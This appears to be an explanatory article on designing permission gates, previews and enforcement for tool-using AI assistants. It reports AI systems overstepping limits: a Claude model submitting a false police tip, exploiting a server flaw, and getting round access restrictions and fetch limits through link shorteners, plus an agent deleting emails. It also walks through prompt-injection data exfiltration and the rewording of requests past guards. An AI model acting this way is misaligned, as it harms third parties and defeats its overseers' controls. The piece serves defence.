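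Under the published procedure, a company rule that allows file edits comes before the rules of the mode, so it could let the assistant edit files in plan mode. A known skill that no rule covers also runs without a prompt unless its developer marked it as needing one. A finance assistant would be safer if it asked whenever no rule matched.

Read-only mode would have stopped the deletions in Yue's inbox, but it might also have stopped the useful work. Her agent used the same kind of typed command to search for emails and to delete them. When both actions go through one general command skill, a gate has to allow both or deny both, unless it can interpret each command.

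Jin and colleagues also give the example of a support assistant with one skill that drafts a reply to a customer and another that sends it. The model can draft freely, but a policy decides whether the reply is sent. The sample policy allows sending only if the confidence is at least 0.9, but the model supplies that number as an input to the call. So although the policy is outside the model, a wrong reply is still sent if the model reports high confidence. A better policy would use facts from the company's records, such as whether the recipient is the customer who opened the ticket.

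When Agentao denies a call, it returns a message telling the model not to try another route, but this is only an instruction, and the model may try one anyway. Jin and colleagues present no measurements of how well the gate works or how much it slows an assistant down.

Some assistants write a short program that calls several skills, so the gate has no single request to inspect. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM's open-source agent CUGA handles this. The software scans the program for calls to sensitive skills before it runs, and if it finds one, it pauses until a person approves. A company can also make the approval automatic. In a demonstration, the agent writes code to delete a database, and the pause stops the code from running.

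A scan shows which skills a program mentions, but it may not show what the program will do with them. A line that issues a refund could be inside a loop that runs forty times, with amounts the program calculates as it runs. The reviewer would approve "issue a refund" without seeing that the program would issue forty. A second gate at the refund skill would catch each call as it happens, with its actual inputs.

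CUGA's policies raised its success rate on 26 back-office tasks from 49.2% to 82.3% with the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Shlomov and colleagues attribute the gains to policies other than the approval step, such as step-by-step procedures and warnings about unreliable services. The results don't show how many harmful actions the approval step prevented.

### When a skill can do too much

A gate also fails if it treats a powerful skill as a harmless one. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and included a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in and submitted the form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

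According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was told never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the model's false tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned about it only when Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later.

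The label "destructive" gave little protection here. A tip doesn't delete or overwrite anything, so it would count as non-destructive under the narrower of the two definitions developers use for skill labels, but it could still have sent detectives after a person who didn't exist. The browser also combined reading pages with submitting forms, and the model only needed the first to find out what was on the page.

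Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of incident. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in the skill that fetches web pages. Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact. It attributes most of them to "persistence", where the model can't finish a task as given and works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

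Gaps in a skill's limits are more dangerous when a model is persistent, because it may keep trying until it finds one. For example, a short link hides its destination, so fetching software that checks only the requested address could let the assistant reach a forbidden site. The software needs to check every address the link forwards to, and refuse the request if any of them is forbidden.

Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. A company whose assistant needs the web can't do the same, but it can restrict the fetch skill to a short list of approved sites and require approval before the assistant submits a form.

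A skill that changes things can also be falsely labeled read-only. OpenAI says ChatGPT's developer mode respects the read-only label, so a mislabeled skill runs without confirmation. Agentao's read-only mode has the same weakness because it relies on the skill's own label.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol recommend network controls or a sandbox wherever a company needs a guarantee. GitHub offers a read-only mode for its skills, but only about 17% of users turn it on. An administrator could make such a mode the default for everyone who doesn't need to make changes. That would limit the damage from a false label, although even a skill that truly only reads can cause harm.

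### When reading is enough to do harm

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data from an assistant: access to private data, exposure to content that an outsider could have written, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Whoever wrote that content may be able to direct the assistant through prompt injection.

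Suppose the finance assistant can look up tenants' bank details, read attachments from suppliers and open web pages. All three skills are correctly labelled read-only. A fraudulent supplier plants an instruction in an invoice, and the assistant follows it by looking up the bank details and opening a web page that the supplier controls, with the details included in the web address. The details have now left the company, although the assistant hasn't edited a record or sent an email.

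A skill that only reads web pages can still leak private data through the addresses it requests. When someone uses a search engine, the search terms usually become part of the address that the browser requests. The site's server receives the whole address before it returns anything, and the site's owner can keep a copy. If the model puts a bank account number into an address, the owner gets that number, even if the page is blank or doesn't exist.

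A before-and-after preview of this request would show no changes, because the request doesn't alter any of the company's records. A test that compares the database before and after would also pass unless the developer recorded outgoing requests. Users are unlikely to notice the request either, since most assistants don't ask for confirmation before reading.

Researchers have demonstrated this on real products. According to Willison, the security company PromptArmor showed in 2025 that Google's coding tool Antigravity could leak data this way. Hidden text in an online guide led the assistant to collect passwords and code from the user's project and send them out by browsing to a malicious site. Other researchers demonstrated an attack that combined a calendar, a malicious event description and a skill that runs code.

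No label on a single skill can show this danger, because it depends on what other skills the assistant has. Searching email is harmless if the assistant has no way to send anything out, but it becomes risky when the user connects a web browser. According to the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, users routinely combine skills from several servers in one session, so nobody may have reviewed the combination.

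The surest remedy is to remove one of the three capabilities. The finance assistant has little need for the open web, so the company could limit its requests to the bank and a few other services. Removing the other two would be much harder, because the assistant's job is to read suppliers' invoices and tenants' payment records. Even with web requests limited, the assistant would still have to email suppliers, and an email can carry bank details as easily as a web address can.

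### Tightening the rules after outside text

A company that can't remove any of the three capabilities can change the rules during the conversation. The gate records whether the assistant has read private data and whether it has read outside text. Once the assistant has read both, the gate holds every call that could send data out.

| What the assistant has just done | Read private data? | Read outside text? | If it now tries to open a web page |
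|---|---|---|---|
| Received the clerk's request | No | No | The page opens |
| Searched Hartwell's invoices | Yes | No | The page opens if the site is approved |
| Opened a PDF from a supplier | Yes | Yes | The clerk has to approve the full address |
| Made another invoice search | Yes | Yes | The clerk still has to approve |

The restriction lasts for the rest of the conversation because the PDF's text stays there too. If the model summarises the PDF, the summary may repeat the planted instruction. The gate has to keep its record outside the conversation, because compaction could otherwise remove the record, as it removed Yue's instruction.

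One of the four labels in the Model Context Protocol can mark a skill that deals with outside entities, but none marks a skill that reads private data. The company's developers would need to list those skills themselves.

The main drawback is that the clerk would have to approve almost every email, because an assistant for supplier invoices reads outside text in almost every task. The clerk may then start approving emails out of habit. Starting a new conversation for each supplier would help, since a planted instruction from one supplier couldn't affect work for another. The gate could also track where each piece of information came from, so that one PDF doesn't make the whole conversation untrusted.

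### PROVISO

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) takes this more precise approach. It divides what the assistant has seen into trusted material, such as the user's request and the company's policy, and external material, such as documents and the results of skills. Anything the model writes after reading external material also counts as external.

In one example, a user asks an assistant to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains a line directing the money to account C. The assistant can take the amount from the invoice, because the user expects it to find the amount there, but it must take the recipient from the user. In general, trusted material must authorise the type of action and its target, while external material may fill in the details.

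PROVISO is a small neural network that sits between the model and the software that runs the calls. It marks each piece of text with its source, so it treats "pay account C" differently when it comes from the user than when it comes from an invoice. Yan and colleagues train the network on examples of actions and their outcomes instead of programming the rule about recipients into it.

It then compares the proposed action with an alternative. In the simpler version, the alternative is to refuse. If p is the probability that the action is unsafe, running it is the right choice with probability 1 − p, and refusing is right with probability p:

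value of refusing − value of running = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Refusing is better when p is above 0.5. Developers can adjust this threshold after testing. A lower threshold stops more attacks but blocks more legitimate actions.

The other version compares two complete attempts at the task, both run in a copy of the system, and carries out the better one. Yan and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions that Garby and colleagues also used. The results for PROVISO and four of the six other defences were:

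| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVISO | 87.63% | 85.41% | 0.28% |
| SecAlign | 88.66% | 83.35% | 3.46% |
| BIPIA | 84.54% | 81.28% | 0.20% |
| Tool Filter | 71.13% | 67.17% | 0.95% |
| PIGuard | 46.39% | 22.34% | 0.52% |

PROVISO's advantage is mostly that it completes more tasks. Slightly fewer attacks succeeded with BIPIA, but its task completion rate under attack was about four percentage points lower. Tool Filter and PIGuard completed far fewer tasks because they restrict the available skills or remove suspicious results. SecAlign completed one more of the 97 ordinary tasks than PROVISO, but more than ten times as many attacks succeeded with it.

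In a separate test of single calls, the simpler version missed one unsafe call and blocked five harmless ones. It also checked third-party packages of instructions and code before installation. On one benchmark, it caught 82.67% of the malicious packages and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. Scanners based on language models caught nearly all the malicious packages but wrongly flagged 7.6% to 13.8% of the harmless ones.

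To get these results, developers have to train PROVISO separately for each setting, using examples with known outcomes. A company with a new finance assistant probably has few recorded attacks to learn from. Comparing two attempts also means paying to run both, in a copy that the software can restore to its earlier state. A company can't do that with a real bank, so it would need a simulated one or the version of PROVISO that only runs or refuses an action.

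Yan and colleagues took their attacks from existing benchmarks and didn't test attackers who adapt to PROVISO. Even a 0.28% success rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 24% chance of at least one success. Yan and colleagues recommend using PROVISO alongside permission controls and human confirmation for irreversible actions.

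### When the request itself is wrong

All these defences help ensure that the assistant does what the user asked, so they don't help if the request itself is a mistake. Suppose Hartwell's second payment of $1,840 was next month's rent, but its accounts staff typed the old invoice number. The clerk mistakes the payment for a duplicate and asks for a refund. The assistant finds the right payment, the preview is accurate, the clerk approves it, and the bank sends exactly $1,840 to Hartwell, which leaves next month's rent unpaid.

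The software could catch this by looking for another invoice of the same amount that is due soon and asking whether the payment belongs to it. This check is useful for a refund skill, but it covers only a mistake that someone anticipated. For other mistakes, the company has to rely on ways to recover. For example, keeping deleted records for 30 days helps whether the clerk or the assistant made the error.

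A fraudster can also deceive the user. The clerk might receive an email that seems to come from Hartwell, with new bank details, and ask the assistant to send the refund there. The recipient comes from her own request, so PROVISO's principle would allow it. A gate that allows refunds only to the account that paid would stop the transfer. Hartwell may really have changed banks, so someone should check by phoning a number the company already had on file. This check delays some legitimate refunds, and it fails if the person calls the number in the email.

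An employee who wants to steal money can approve every preview, so the company needs checks that don't depend on that employee, such as a second approver and a daily limit at the bank. The assistant should also act with the employee's permissions, not those of a powerful shared account. Otherwise, someone who isn't allowed to issue refunds could issue one through the assistant. Even with these checks, two employees working together could issue a false refund.

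CUGA starts the conversation with a check that Shlomov and colleagues call an Intent Guard. It compares the user's request with a list of banned ones, first by keyword and then by similarity of meaning, and ends the task if it finds a match. In the demonstration, it blocks a request to delete every contact in the customer database, whether the user meant harm or made a mistake.

In the same demonstration, a reworded request gets past the guard, and the agent proceeds until the approval step pauses its code. That pause protects the company only if someone other than the person who reworded the request must approve the deletion.

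Models can also learn to recognise harmful requests. On a benchmark of 300 harmful tasks for command-line assistants, a defence called PROVISO reduced the measured harm score to zero and completed all 80 ordinary tasks. The next best defence scored 2.65 for harm and completed 35 of the 80. But Yan and colleagues trained PROVISO on labelled examples for that kind of task. A refund to a thief may also look exactly like any other refund, and a person can divide a harmful job into steps that each seem acceptable.

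### Which safeguards help with which failures

The table compares four safeguards. "Enforcement" means the gates, credentials and network limits that apply regardless of what the model generates. "Stops" applies only to the actions a safeguard covers. For example, a read-only database password doesn't limit what the assistant can do with a second password for the mail system.

| Failure | Sorting skills | Preview | Confirmation | Enforcement |
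|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignores or loses an instruction to ask first | Untouched | Untouched if the model has to produce it | Untouched if the model has to ask | Stops |
| A skill has a false read-only label | Reduces, if the company tests the label | Untouched | Untouched, because the software doesn't ask | Stops changes that the credentials forbid |
| One skill can both read and act | Reduces, if the developer splits it | Reduces | Reduces | Stops, if the acting part is blocked |
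| Private data leaks through a read-only skill | Reduces, if the labels cover outside contact | Reduces, if it shows the full address | Reduces, if reads can wait too | Stops, if no outward channel remains; otherwise reduces |
| A planted instruction changes a payment | Untouched | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| The user asks for the wrong thing by mistake | Untouched | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces, through limits and specific checks |
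| The user intends harm | Untouched | Untouched | Reduces only with a second person | Reduces |
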